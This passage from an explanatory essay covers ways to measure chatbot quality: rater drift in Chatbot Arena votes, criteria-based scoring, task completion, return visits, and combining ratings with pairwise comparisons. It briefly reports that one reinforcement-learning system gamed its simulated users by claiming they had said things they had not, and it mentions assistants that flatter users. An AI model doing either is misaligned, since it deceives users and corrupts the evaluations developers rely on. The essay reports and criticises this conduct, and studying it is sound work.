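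During 2024, "both are bad" votes increased by about 14 points, but the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend. That share had fallen in the first months of the data, when there were few votes, so its stability is clearest in the later period.

Harder questions seem to explain little of the increase. Adjusting for the language, content, difficulty and length of the prompts reduced it only from 1.71 points a month to 1.57, and it was still 1.30 on easy English prompts with a single message. The increase also appeared when the researchers compared the same voter's verdicts over time, using internet addresses to identify voters. Voters who arrived later were harsher from their first vote. The data contain no prompt text, so these checks could have missed some change in what people asked. The researchers also can't tell whether people expected more or had become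 better at spotting mistakes.

Across the whole platform, visitors' rising standards almost exactly offset the improvement in models. An average model from August 2024 would have scored about 78% against an average one from May 2023. Yet the share of comparisons in which visitors voted "both are bad" did not fall. It was 19.4% at the beginning and 20.6% at the end.

Developers can correct for the drift by keeping some unchanged models in the evaluation. If approval of a product falls by 7 points while approval of the unchanged models falls by 8, the product has probably improved slightly relative to them. For each model, Chen and colleagues estimated each month's drift from the pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted it from the model's results. This correction reduced the average trend among 18 unchanged models from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

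The correction is appropriate for measuring whether the product has changed, but not whether users are satisfied, because people who now expect more are less satisfied with the same answer. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing both the corrected and uncorrected figures.

### Criteria, completed tasks and return visits

Another way to measure level is to ask what the user wants and check whether the response provides it. A user might want a dinner that takes under 30 minutes, contains no meat and uses up some spinach. A recipe that meets two of these three criteria scores 67%, whatever the baseline.

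Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) use a measure of this kind in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*. One of their examples is a question about treating back pain, where a physical therapist wants clinical detail and a patient wants simple instructions. Their system, CAPE, learns from complete profiles of other users which preferences tend to go together. It asks a new user up to five questions, choosing each one based on the earlier answers, and predicts the preferences it didn't ask about. GPT-4.1 then writes a response to fit the predicted profile. In tests on medical, mathematical, social and common-sense questions, these responses scored 80.8% for alignment with users' preferences, compared with 68.5% for a system trained by reinforcement learning.

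Unlike a win rate, the 80.8% indicates how fully the response gave the user what they wanted. But it depends on the list of criteria being right. Each simulated user cared about only two to four criteria on average, and real users may care about something that isn't on the list or not realise what they want until they see it. For example, a recipe can be quick, meatless and full of spinach but still unappetising. The measure also depends on how realistically the simulated users behave. When the researchers made them more talkative, the system trained by reinforcement learning learned to claim that the user had said things they hadn't, and the simulated user accepted this, whereas a real user would probably have objected.

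Task completion is less subjective than an opinion and measures more directly whether a response served its purpose. If a user asks for a program, the developer can check whether it runs and does what the user asked. But many requests have no clear end point, and a developer seldom learns whether someone cooked the dinner an assistant suggested. Task completion also ignores how much effort the user spent. Two assistants may both produce working programs, one at the first attempt and the other after an hour of corrections. In GDPval, experts compare finished pieces of work, but their verdicts don't establish whether a client would have accepted either one.

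Return visits are a poor measure of satisfaction, although they show what people do over a longer period and companies can count them without surveying users. People may return out of habit, because their employer pays for the product, or because it flatters them, as participants in the flattery experiments were inclined to do. A good answer can also remove the reason to return. Someone with a tax question may come back five times in one evening because the answer was confusing, when a clear answer might have kept them away until next year.

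### Combining ratings with comparisons

Ratings measure roughly how good an item is, and comparisons measure small differences well, so a developer could use both. Goldberger and Rudi study how to combine them to pick the best few items from a large pool with a limited number of human judgments. Their method assumes that each item has one latent utility, which affects both its chance of a thumbs-up and its chance of winning a comparison. After each judgment, the method updates its estimates for all the items and selects the next rating or comparison that should be most useful for its cost. Ratings are most useful early, to separate good items from bad ones, and comparisons are most useful later, to rank the good ones.

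Judgments of one item can also affect the estimates for others. Suppose evaluators prefer A to B, C to D, and B to C. The last judgment raises the estimate for B, and so for A, which beat B. It lowers the estimates for C and D. If someone then rates B, that rating affects all four estimates.

In simulations, the method did better than the few existing alternatives, but Goldberger and Rudi haven't tested it with people. It is also designed to find the best items, not to measure satisfaction. Ratings provide information about the average utility of the whole pool, but the researchers deliberately give this information no value because raising every utility by the same amount doesn't change which items are best. A developer who wants to know whether users are satisfied needs that average, and comparisons don't provide it.

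Such a developer could get it by having users rate the baseline. Suppose users who receive only the baseline response find it good enough 40% of the time. On the scale used at the beginning of this section, the baseline's utility is log(0.4/0.6), or about −0.4. A response with a 90% win rate is 2.2 units better, so its utility is about 1.8, and users should find it good enough 86% of the time. The developer needs ratings of only one response per prompt and can then estimate the level of every response that has been compared with it.

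This estimate assumes that one utility explains both kinds of judgment, and the dictionary experiment casts doubt on that assumption. The developer should therefore also show the new response alone to some users. If they find it good enough 60% of the time rather than the estimated 86%, either the comparison exaggerated the improvement or users noticed something side by side that they overlook in a single response.

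Chen and colleagues suggest asking users at the same time which answer is better and whether each is acceptable. This would take little extra effort on a platform like Chatbot Arena and would distinguish two good answers from two bad ones. However, a user who can see both answers isn't judging either one alone. The developer could instead show one answer, ask whether it is good enough for the user's purpose, and only then reveal the other and ask for a choice. Only the first answer would get an independent rating, and having just approved of it may make people more likely to choose it, so half the users would have to see the new response first and half the baseline.
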